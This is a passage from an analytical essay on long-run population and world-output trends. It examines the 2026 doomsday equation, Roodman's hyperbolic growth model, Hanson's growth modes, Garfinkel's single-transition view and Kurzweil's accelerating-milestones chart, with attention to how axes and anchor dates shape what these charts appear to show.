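| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.63 ha | 0.73 ha |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.51 ha | 0.73 ha |
| 1990s | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.35 ha | 0.73 ha |
| 2000s | 1.3% | 4.6% | 0.27 ha | 0.73 ha |
| 2010s | 1.2% | 8.9% | 0.21 ha | 0.74 ha |

On the semi-log chart, the line for actual population is steeper than the doomsday curve in the 1960s, roughly parallel to it in the 1970s and flatter from then on. Population was ahead of the curve by then, so the two lines did not cross until about 1994, halfway to doomsday. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes population as still ahead of schedule at that point, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) has it starting to fall behind around 1993. Both descriptions are reasonable because the lines were crossing around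 that time.

On the chart of land per person, the equation's curve is an almost straight line that reaches zero in November 2026. The line for the actual data begins to level off in the 1970s and now stands at about 1.6 hectares. A reciprocal chart that starts early enough can almost hide this difference. If the chart begins in year 1, when each person had about 80 hectares by the atlas's estimate, the gap between the curve and the data in 2025 is only 2% of the chart's height, even though the equation was wrong by a factor of almost twelve that year.

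IBTimes UK puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3% in 1963, five years before Roodman's peak. The earlier date probably reflects the rebound in births after China's famine of 1959 to 1961. By either account, the exceptional period for population growth was the 1960s, and the rate is now under 1% a year.

Friday 13 November 2026 has passed. A month earlier, DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. The UN's 2024 projections show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slightly. Those projections depend on future fertility, which the demographer Peter McDonald considers difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

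### Why growth slowed

Demographers explain the rise and fall of the growth rate by the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Scientific American's *The History of the Human Population* (1974) attributes the earlier, fairly stable population to high birth rates balanced by high death rates. Better nutrition, sanitation and medicine reduced deaths while births remained high, so population grew faster and faster. Fertility then fell as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, and more families moved to cities.

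Until the demographic transition, better living conditions led to more surviving children and so to faster population growth. The doomsday equation depended on this link, which broke when people began choosing to have fewer children than they could support. Population and technology both kept rising, but the population growth rate fell.

Crowding and hunger did not cause the slowdown, so the biologists' S-curve did not explain it either. Scientific American's *Population* (1963) came closer to an explanation. It calculated that population would multiply sixfold in a century at the growth rate of the time, but expected people acting in their own private interest to bring the rate down. It based this on what parents wanted, which a chart of past population totals cannot show on either linear or logarithmic axes.

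Von Foerster and his co-authors allowed for a deliberate slowdown. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly without any such mechanism. Population still grows because the death rate has fallen too.

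### Alexander on 1960 as the turning point

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Christiano, argued that 1960 was also a turning point for the world economy. He plotted the time the economy took to double against the number of years before 2020, both on logarithmic axes. The points fell roughly along a straight line from ancient times until around 1960, when the doubling time stopped falling. Extending that line would have given infinite growth in the early twenty-first century.

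Alexander's explanation starts from the same feedback as the doomsday equation. Every person has some chance of making a discovery, discoveries raise the amount of food and other goods, and for most of history the extra goods supported more people, who made more discoveries. When population growth stopped accelerating, growth in the number of potential inventors did too. Alexander acknowledges that the match cannot be exact, because a growing share of people became researchers while discoveries became harder to make. Machines did some of the work that additional people would have done, but they could not make discoveries. He suggests that AI able to do research could restart the feedback.

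In this account, total output stayed on its earlier path through the Industrial Revolution, but it began to grow faster than population could. The extra output raised income per person, which would explain how CORE's chart could bend sharply while the world total followed a smooth trend.

Alexander wrote that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, which is somewhat early. Population grew faster than the doomsday curve throughout the 1960s, and clearly more slowly only from the 1980s. The equation appeared in 1960, but the data do not show that it failed that year.

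A reader also objected to the anchor date of 2020, which Alexander called a random year, chosen to avoid negative numbers on a logarithmic axis. When the reader moved the anchor to 2050 or 2100, the most recent points bunched together and one straight line could pass through almost all of them. The years from 1960 to 2010 take up 0.78 of a tenfold step with the anchor at 2020, but only 0.19 with the anchor at 2100. Alexander replied with a chart by Christiano that needs no anchor because its horizontal axis shows the size of the economy instead of time. Alexander said it shows the same pattern. The end of the acceleration is therefore in the output data, though the choice of 2020 made it look more prominent.

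## World output since 10,000 BCE in three charts

A year after Alexander's post, Roodman plotted one series of gross world product (GWP) three ways, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the axes from the data. In 1990 dollars, GWP rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $78 billion in year 1, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman wanted to know whether the farming and industrial revolutions were breaks in this history or ordinary fluctuations around a long trend.

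### The same series on three sets of axes

On the linear chart, the line in 1820 is at 1% of its final height. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the line rises through the upper half in the last 0.16% of the chart's width.

The semi-log chart spreads the 46,000-fold rise over 4.7 tenfold steps. Roodman added the best-fitting straight line to show how badly constant growth describes the series. Growth averaged 0.005% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and 2.3% from 1820 to 2019, so the curve is about 500 times steeper in the last period than in the first. The chart still looks like a hockey stick because the last 200 years take up 43% of its height but only 1.7% of its width.

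The log-log chart plots time as years before 2047. The last 200 years now take up 35% of the width, while the ten millennia before year 1 shrink from 83% to 29%. The points fall close to a straight line, and Roodman describes the two revolutions as "gentle ripples on a long-term climb".

World output departs from Roodman's line by more than the chart suggests. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Extended backwards, it gives about $37 billion for year 1 and $2.9 trillion for 1870, but the estimates for those years are $78 billion and $1.1 trillion. Estimated output was therefore more than twice the line's value in year 1 and less than two-fifths of it in 1870. The chart covers such a wide range that even the 1870 gap takes up less than a tenth of its height.

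### Where 2047 comes from

Roodman's model starts from the equation in which the growth rate depends on size, and adds two terms. Informally,

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is GWP and δ is a constant rate of decay or growth that does not depend on size. A shock changes Y, and Y affects all later growth, so a plague or an early invention can shift the path for centuries. In one batch of 20 simulated histories, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE.

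Roodman chose the constants that make each observed level of output most probable given the one before it. He estimated the scale effect B at 0.55, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.05. By this estimate, an economy twice as large grows almost one and a half times as fast. The estimate is 11 standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth, but this comparison assumes that the model has the right form.

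Roodman then calculated when output paths starting from the 2019 level would reach infinity. Half of them do so by 2047, and the 95% margin on this median date is 16 years either way. He does not expect infinite output, and takes this result as a sign that the model omits something that matters at very high growth rates, such as the time innovations need to spread.

The date also depends on which observations are used. Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE, because earlier figures are more conjectural and the evolution of language probably changed how technology spread. After 1950 he used roughly one observation per decade, to keep short-term cycles from distorting B. With annual data, the median date moves to 2073. Series going back a million years give 2041 with decade-by-decade data and 2060 with annual data. When he stopped the preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding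 the data through 2019 pushed it back sixteen years, so the singular date was 31 years ahead in 2000 and 28 years ahead in 2019.

Any of these dates could anchor a chart. The main chart in Roodman's technical paper counts back from 2050, as does a chart by Hanson, who called that date "somewhat arbitrary". The table applies four anchors to Roodman's series. Its last column divides the slope between 2010 and 2019 by the average slope of the whole series, so a value below 1 means that recent growth looks like a slowdown.

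| Anchor date | Where it appears | Width taken up by the last 200 years | Relative slope, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Alexander's chart | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2047 | Roodman's essay | 35% | 0.64 |
| 2050 | Roodman's paper, Hanson's chart | 34% | 0.69 |
| 2100 | a suggestion by Alexander's reader | 25% | 1.40 |

World output grew by about 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. That growth looks almost flat when the chart is anchored at 2020, but looks like a new acceleration when it is anchored at 2100.

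### Growth against the size of the economy

Like Christiano's chart, a chart of the growth rate against the size of the economy needs no anchor date. If the growth rate is s × Y^B, then

log(growth rate) = log(s) + B × log(Y)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope B. Exponential growth gives a level line, and hyperbolic growth gives a rising one.

Hanson drew such a chart in 2000 and noted that it is noisier but avoids the choice of a reference date. AI Impacts plots the economy's doubling time, which falls as growth speeds up, against the logarithm of GWP, and marks dates with lines across the chart. It describes the growth rate as rising roughly linearly with the size of the economy. Taken literally, that would mean a B of 1, but its own figures imply 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman's series gives the following growth rates.

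| Period | Output at the start ($ billion) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 22 | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 274 | 0.31% |
| 1820–1913 | 741 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 | 3.7% |

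The growth rate generally rises with the size of the economy until the mid-twentieth century, then stops rising. The economy of 2000 to 2019 was on average between five and six times as large as that of 1950 to 1973. With a B of 0.55, it should have grown about 2.6 times as fast, but it grew more slowly.

The earlier rows are much less reliable. An error in one estimate of output changes two growth rates, in opposite directions. If output in year 1 was really $50 billion, for instance, growth was about 0.08% a year in the millennium before and 0.09% in the millennium after, so the apparent slowdown of the first millennium disappears.

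### Roodman's test of the trend

To test whether the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated thousands of paths from then to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data.

Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years already included some industrial growth. If the model were right, the 14 results would be independent of each other and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The chance of three consecutive results above the 90th percentile anywhere in the sequence would then be about 1%. The four results since 1990 are all low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier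 than would be expected from earlier history.

Another weakness of Roodman's equation is that its random shocks get proportionally larger as the economy grows. His constants imply a typical shock of about half a percentage point a year in 10,000 BCE and about ten points in 2019. But in his data, annual growth stayed between −1% and 6% from 2000 to 2019. He chose this form because it keeps the equation solvable, and he acknowledged that it may misjudge how random economic history has been.

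The test seems to conflict with the log-log chart, on which the industrial revolution is a ripple. A simple calculation explains the difference. Without shocks and decay, the growth rate on a hyperbola is

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left)

With a B of 0.55 and a singular date of 2047, this gives growth of 0.8% a year for 1820. Actual growth from 1820 to 1870 was also about 0.8% a year, so the period looks normal on the finished chart. But Roodman derived both B and 2047 from data that include the industrial revolution and everything after it, so a forecaster in 1700 would have had neither number. The smoothness of the third chart is therefore poor evidence that the industrial revolution continued an existing trend. The out-of-sample test is better evidence, and it suggests that the industrial revolution did not continue one.

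For 2019, the formula gives growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was about 3.6%. Output was still only about 7% below Roodman's line that year, so a reader of the chart could easily miss the shortfall in growth. World population left the doomsday curve in the same way. The gap in output should widen quickly. For 2026, Roodman's line gives about $133 trillion, 80% more than in 2019, whereas seven years of growth at 3.6% would add 28%.

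### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, interprets the history of world output as a few eras of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes. In the simplest version of his model, world output is a sum of exponential terms. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice, then overtake the others and determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

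He preferred a version that also allows for sudden or gradual transitions. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger value makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson fitted this model to a series covering two million years, with the following results.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
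|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

He estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour and so replaced it, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better technology. The change to industry was therefore so gradual that the new mode would not make up most of the economy until 2020.

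Hanson reported an average error of 1.7% for this model and 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. Part of the advantage comes from his model having eight adjustable constants, compared with three for a simple hyperbola. He also used data up to 1900 to test the models' predictions for the twentieth century, when world output grew 37-fold. A sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth.

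To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by about as much as it had in earlier transitions. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The start date of the next mode is less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as earlier modes had, the next one should have started in 1976 or 1996, before he made the forecast. Other ways of comparing the modes gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

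The forecast rests on three ratios, one of which compares the spread of early humans with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which is not economic growth. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a revised version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Growth since 2000 has also been slower than Hanson's preferred model implies. When two modes contribute equally, the growth rate is the average of their separate rates, which for farming and industry in 2020 is about 5.5% a year. The latest mode in his sum of four exponentials doubles output every 15 years, or about 4.7% growth a year, but actual output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Roodman's hyperbola and both of Hanson's models all imply faster growth than occurred, though the four-exponential version comes closest.

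### How reliable the ancient figures are

Both readings depend on estimates for periods that left few records. Roodman took his measure of uncertainty from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate researchers use. Its margin of error is 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE does not state how likely the true figure is to lie within these margins.

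Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Income estimates can disagree even about whether income rose or fell. Maddison estimates that average world income fell from $467 in year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500, while De Long's method gives a large rise in the first millennium and almost none between 1000 and 1500. Roodman's method of filling gaps in the data produces a fall in world income between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

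The figures for hunting societies are less reliable. Hanson replaced Deevey's early population numbers with newer ones, including Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people for the period from 1,000,000 to 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that Weiss had assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.65 million. Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. With the corrected figure, population would have been higher then than in 10,000 BCE, and Hanson's data would no longer show steady growth among hunting societies. Roodman kept Deevey's numbers, but only because he thought nobody had clearly improved on them.

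Roodman gave ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also refitted the model twice, once after dividing the earliest figure by 2.7 and reducing later figures by less, and once after raising the figures in the same way. B ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 and the median singular date from 2043 to 2050. The size of the total rise therefore matters little to the result. But each refit moves all the estimates in the same direction, so this check cannot show whether independent errors have hidden or created a break in the middle of the series.

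### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. It holds that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He traced the claim to Kremer's 1993 paper.

Garfinkel argued that the data cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily or sped up during a transition of a few centuries from farming to industrial economies. When he fitted population data up to 1700, the range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. He did not treat this as proof of exponential growth, because he considered the data too poor to support either conclusion. Even for 1500 to 1800, population figures for most of the world are guesses. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of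 China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

Garfinkel based his positive case on economic history. Before industry, most people worked in farming, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, and goods and news travelled at the speed of wind or animals. Few people had any education, and organised research hardly existed. These conditions changed within the same few centuries, and he thought the changes together could explain a large rise in growth. He also pointed to modern countries that stagnate under bad institutions and then grow rapidly once those institutions are gone, without much change in population. Part of the growth after 1500 may have been a one-off gain from the spread of American crops such as potatoes and maize to the rest of the world.

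Christiano objected that a list of factors does not explain why they all changed together. He also argued that growth must have accelerated before the industrial revolution. Output rose about fivefold between year 1 and 1700, and at that rate it would have risen 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before year 1. Given Roodman's figure for year 1, output in 10,000 BCE would then have supported only about 15,000 people at subsistence level, but the usual estimate of the population is 4 million. Even if these figures contain very large errors, his conclusion is hard to avoid.

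But the acceleration that Christiano identified came mostly at the start of the period. In Roodman's series, growth averaged 0.073% a year from 5000 BCE to year 1 and 0.083% from then until 1500. Output rose more than 130-fold over those 6,500 years, so with a B of 0.55 the growth rate should have risen about 15-fold. Instead, the two averages are nearly equal, with doubling times of 950 and 830 years, close to Hanson's 909 for farming. The series therefore fits an early acceleration, a long period of roughly constant growth and a second acceleration after 1500 at least as well as it fits a smooth trend. Garfinkel had also gathered radiocarbon research suggesting that farming set off separate population surges in different regions, though he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that this research was nearly worthless for the question.

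Garfinkel did not claim that a single transition was more likely than noisy hyperbolic growth. He thought the two about equally plausible.

### Replies and later assessments

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds zero, since any positive value leads to a singularity. Evidence against Kremer's estimate of about 1 is therefore not evidence against Roodman's 0.55. The reply is mathematically correct, but Garfinkel's range for population before 1700 includes zero and stops just short of 0.55, so those data do not show whether there was any general acceleration before industry.

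Roodman also complained that most writers compare such models without specifying how the random errors behave, so there is no firm way to decide which model fits better. He conceded that it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he singled out the radiocarbon research as his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper. But he added that episodes can lead to extreme forecasts. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every few weeks, the one after it might follow within days.

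Roodman thinks economic theory makes acceleration likely. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four double within a generation, output quadruples, because twice as much labour, equipment and skill is combined with technology that is twice as productive. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock gains four units in the next generation, rising from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In this framework, the growth rate stays constant only if the economist assumes that an important input, usually technology, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

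Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, at first accepted this argument and later changed his mind. Some newer models explain steady growth by the falling returns to research. If each 1% improvement in technology takes more researchers than the last, an exponentially growing number of researchers produces exponential progress. Davidson thought that the acceleration in Roodman's model depends mainly on extra output leading to extra people, and that this link broke around 1880. The newer models can explain growth before and after that change, so he trusted them more for forecasts. Like Alexander, he allowed that AI could restore the link.

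Davidson also tested how Roodman's forecasts depend on the starting growth rate. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, because it calculates growth from the size of the economy without using the recent growth rate. It predicts growth of 30% a year by 2043. When Davidson made it start from 3.5%, the average of the previous two decades, that date moved to about 2075. Starting from 2%, the recent rate in the richest countries, moved it to 2110 or later. He regarded these corrections as rough and possibly too large. He concluded that the model shows that growth could accelerate dramatically but is a poor guide to when.

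Holden Karnofsky, another of Roodman's colleagues, had used accelerating growth in his own arguments about the future. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he called the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with that pattern and wrote that he was far from confident about it. That description seems fair for the period before 1500. There is much stronger evidence that growth increased greatly after that date and that the increase stopped in the second half of the twentieth century.

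### What each reading implies for the present

On Roodman's trend, the present lies near the end of an acceleration that has lasted twelve thousand years. The trend implies growth of 8.6% a year in 2026, 21 years before the singular date. Actual growth was already far below the trend in 2019, so anyone who accepts the trend must either treat recent decades as a pause or conclude that it has ended. Roodman left both possibilities open and noted that earlier slowdowns had given way to bursts of innovation.

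Hanson sees the present as an ordinary stretch of the industrial mode, between two transitions. Growth could stay steady until shortly before the next one. In one example, where a transition begins in 2041, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. A 6% increase would take a growth rate of 4% to 4.24%, well within normal variation. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

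If Garfinkel is right that there was a single transition, it began a few centuries ago and the present is part of its aftermath. Modern growth is still exceptional compared with everything before it, but it does not continue a longer-term trend, and there is no series of earlier steps from which to predict another. Garfinkel asked whether growth over the next several centuries will stay steady, rise radically or decline towards zero. If there was only one transition, answering that question requires studying the causes and limits of modern growth, because output before 1700 provides little evidence about either.

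Growth over the coming decade will test Roodman's line more strongly than better ancient data could. By 2037, the line implies growth of about 18% a year and output of $500 trillion, while steady growth of 3.6% a year from 2019 would bring output to about $139 trillion.

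## Kurzweil's chart of accelerating milestones

Charts of population and output track quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" plots the dates of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, so its shape also depends on which events he considers important. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses the chart to argue that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process. He defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects it around 2045. He says that growth rates will remain finite, so his Singularity is looser than that of a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a specific date.

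### The chart and its variants

The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, from ten billion to ten, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next milestone. Both axes are logarithmic. The origin of life appears at the top left, two billion years before the first complex cells, and the personal computer appears at the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points between them lie close to a straight line, along which the gap to the next milestone is roughly half the milestone's age. For example, a milestone from a million years ago is followed by another about 500,000 years later, and one from a thousand years ago is followed by another about 500 years later.

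Kurzweil also printed a semi-log version with a linear time axis. The axis covers four billion years, so everything since the invention of farming falls within its last 0.00025%. He said this version shows the acceleration more dramatically but hides the details.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had picked events to fit the line. A third chart combines fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ on dates and on which events matter, so the line becomes a thick band with the same slope. He concluded that the straight line does not depend on his selection of events.

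### The dispute over extending the line

In *The Singularity*, published in the *Washington Monthly* in September 2005, Kevin Drum complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month, where it implied major inventions about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil about the future of computers, but objected that, according to the chart, the Singularity should already have been imminent, not 40 years away.

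If each gap is half the time before the present, the gap one month before the present is about two weeks, so Drum's reading of a scanned page was reasonable. Getting from 30 years to one month by repeated halving takes eight or nine more milestones. The Web could be one, but it is hard to think of the rest. There was an innocent reason for stopping at the personal computer. A milestone can't be plotted until its successor is known, and in 2005 nobody knew what would follow the Web. But that successor was due in about 1997 according to the trend line, so leaving out the Web also hid a possible failure of the trend.

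Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a log-log chart should not be extended, partly because a logarithmic time axis cannot continue into the future. He meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. For forecasts, he recommended using a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and checking that the trend would not reach a limit.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, Kelly discussed Drum's extended chart and argued that "ANY log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at Time 0", meaning now. He thought someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then, as would someone drawing it when radio was invented or when cities first appeared. He added that an exponential on a linear chart seems to turn vertical wherever the chart ends, which is the moving knee again. He concluded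 that the singularity is always near and therefore meaningless.

In his May 2006 response, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but mattered far more. He also explained that he took the word "singularity" from the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see, and did not mean a point of infinite growth.

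Kurzweil is right that his chart cannot forecast anything, but his rule about axes is too strict. Extending a straight line assumes that the same relationship will continue, whether the chart is semi-log or log-log. Von Foerster's group extended a log-log line, and it stayed close to the actual population for more than 30 years. The problem with Drum's extension is the anchor date. If the gaps are proportional to the years before 2005, they must shrink to zero in 2005, and that date was chosen because the book was published then, not because of anything in the history of life or technology.

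By Kurzweil's own rule, the milestones cannot be used for forecasting on his other chart either, because they form a curve when the time axis is linear. His 2045 date must therefore rest on trends in computing. The Arpanet example is a claim about levels and needs evidence about when a network becomes large enough to change people's lives.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, made a remark much like Kelly's, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" (Altman, 2025). He expected the singularity to happen bit by bit, with each new wonder soon becoming routine. Fortune (2026) reported that comments by Altman and Elon Musk in the summer of 2026 had drawn new attention to the term "singularity".

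Altman's essay opens by claiming that humanity is already past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". A curve that looks vertical from every date cannot support this claim. It has to be judged on other evidence, such as the reports he cites from scientists that AI has made them two or three times as productive.

When Kelly republished his essay in early 2026, a reader objected that the singularity had never really been about rates, and compared it to a phase transition, in which the rules of a system change abruptly while the underlying variable changes smoothly. If water is heated by one degree a minute, its temperature follows a straight line on a chart up to the boiling point, with no sign on the line that the water is about to boil. Kelly conceded that he had confused this kind of transition with runaway growth in intelligence, and said that a transition could come "any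 day now". His 2006 essay had allowed for such transitions, comparing them to the emergence of language, but had argued that people living through one would not notice it.

Given this objection, a smooth line on any of these charts is not evidence for or against a threshold ahead.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a Hacker News discussion of the republished essay, readers raised a more mathematical problem. One pointed out that Kelly assumes exponential growth, while growth rates rise in both economic history and formal models of a singularity. Another agreed that an exponential looks the same from every point, but noted that a human lifetime has a fixed length, so fitting the industrial revolution's amount of change into one lifetime would matter whatever the shape of the curve.

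### Whether every log-log chart shows a singularity now

Kelly's claim about log-log charts is false for exponential growth. A quantity growing at 2% a year is already at 98% of its final value one year before the anchor date, so its curve is almost flat where Kelly expected it to shoot up.

The claim is true of power laws in the time before the anchor. If u is the number of years before the anchor date, they have the form

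y = C / u^p

where C and p are positive constants. This is a straight line on a log-log chart, and y grows without limit as u approaches zero. Kurzweil's milestones behave like this with p equal to 1. If each gap is about half of u, the number of milestones per year is about 2/u, which becomes infinite at the anchor.

Whether a series of events follows a power law depends on the events as well as the axes, so a log-log chart does not make evenly spaced events appear to accelerate. If a milestone happened exactly once a century, every gap would be 100 years and the points would form a level line. If milestones became rarer, the gaps would lengthen towards the present and the line would rise to the right.

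The chart is biased toward short gaps at its recent end. It can show a gap between milestones only after the second milestone has happened, so no gap can be longer than the time since it began. Suppose people in later centuries would judge that the next milestone comparable to the personal computer is still 200 years away. A chart drawn in 2005 could not show that gap, and would probably show a smaller event as the next milestone instead.

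The strongest way to create a straight line is to choose milestones that are evenly spaced in logarithmic time. Suppose each milestone is a fraction q as old as the one before it. The next milestone after one that happened u years ago then happened q × u years ago, and the gap between them is

gap = (1 − q) × u

Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(1 − q) + log(u)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1 for any value of q. The spacing doesn't have to be very regular. If q varies between 0.2 and 0.8, the gaps range from 80% to 20% of u. That fourfold spread covers only 0.6 of a tenfold step, on a chart that spans nine such steps. An author who picks about three events from each tenfold step of history will get a fairly straight line, whatever the events are.

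### What Franklin would have seen

An example can test Kelly's claim about 1800. Suppose six milestones happened 6,560, 3,280, 1,640, 820, 410 and 205 years before 2005. The gap between each milestone and the next is then half the time from the earlier one to 2005, so the points form a straight line on a chart anchored at that date. The sixth milestone falls in 1800, so Franklin would have known about all six. Each ratio in the table is the gap to the next milestone divided by the time between the milestone and the anchor.

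| Years before 2005 | Years to next milestone | Ratio, anchor at 2005 | Years before 1800 | Ratio, anchor at 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,560 | 3,280 | 0.50 | 6,355 | 0.52 |
| 3,280 | 1,640 | 0.50 | 3,075 | 0.53 |
| 1,640 | 820 | 0.50 | 1,435 | 0.57 |
| 820 | 410 | 0.50 | 615 | 0.67 |
| 410 | 205 | 0.50 | 205 | 1.00 |

When time is counted back from 1800, the ratio rises from 0.52 to 1 and the line bends. Its slope falls from 0.95 between the first two points to 0.63 between the last two, so the gaps seem to shrink more and more slowly relative to the time left.

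Franklin could have done better without a chart, by noticing that each gap was half the one before, from 3,280 years down to 205. If he had expected the halving to continue, the next gaps would have been about 103, 51 and 26 years, and all the future gaps would have totaled 205 years. He would have predicted a singularity in 2005, not in 1800. A fixed list of events therefore does not look the same from every date, because a hyperbola has its own singular date.

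Franklin would have seen a singularity in 1800 only if he had used a different list, with milestones 6,560, 3,280, 1,640, 820, 410 and 205 years before his own time. The last four would fall in AD 160, 980, 1390 and 1595. Kelly's argument therefore works if people in every age choose milestones from their own viewpoint, with more detail for the times closest to their own.

### How authors choose milestones

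The biological part of Kurzweil's list follows human ancestry through ever smaller groups, from mammals and primates to the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo* and finally *Homo sapiens*. Each group is younger than the one that contains it. The same ranks for lions would probably also crowd towards the present, so the crowding alone is not evidence of an approaching singularity.

The fifteen lists provide less independent support than Kurzweil suggested. Modis, who compiled them for his own research, admitted that only twelve were independent. Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, sent him a list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Most of the others came from specialists who covered a limited stretch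 of history in the detail their field required.

Modis started with 302 milestones. He counted them in time intervals that widen with distance from the present, and used the clusters to define 28 "canonical" milestones. This method favours even spacing in logarithmic time. The 28 dates run from 15.5 billion years to five years before 2000, and on average each milestone is 0.45 times as old as the one before.

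Averaging the dates in each cluster also moved some events. The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late. In Modis's 2012 table, farming comes before techniques for starting fire, probably because of a misprint. Swapping the two labels would not change the chart, since only the dates affect the line.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern but doubted it. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* first applies it to computing, listing the first mechanical calculator (1623), Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer (1830s), the theory and construction of working computers (1930s to 1941) and the World Wide Web (1990). The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. He expected the next breakthrough by 2015 and convergence between 2030 and 2040. The pattern depends on leaving out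 the transistor, which he classed with the predictable improvements in switches. Modis counted the transistor among his canonical milestones.

In a survey of the history of AI titled *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) then extended the pattern to 40,000 years of human history, but asked whether it might be a by-product of human memory, which may give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past. If people remember one great event from the last 25 years, one from the 25 years before that, one from the previous 50 and one from the previous 100, their milestones will always seem to converge on the present.

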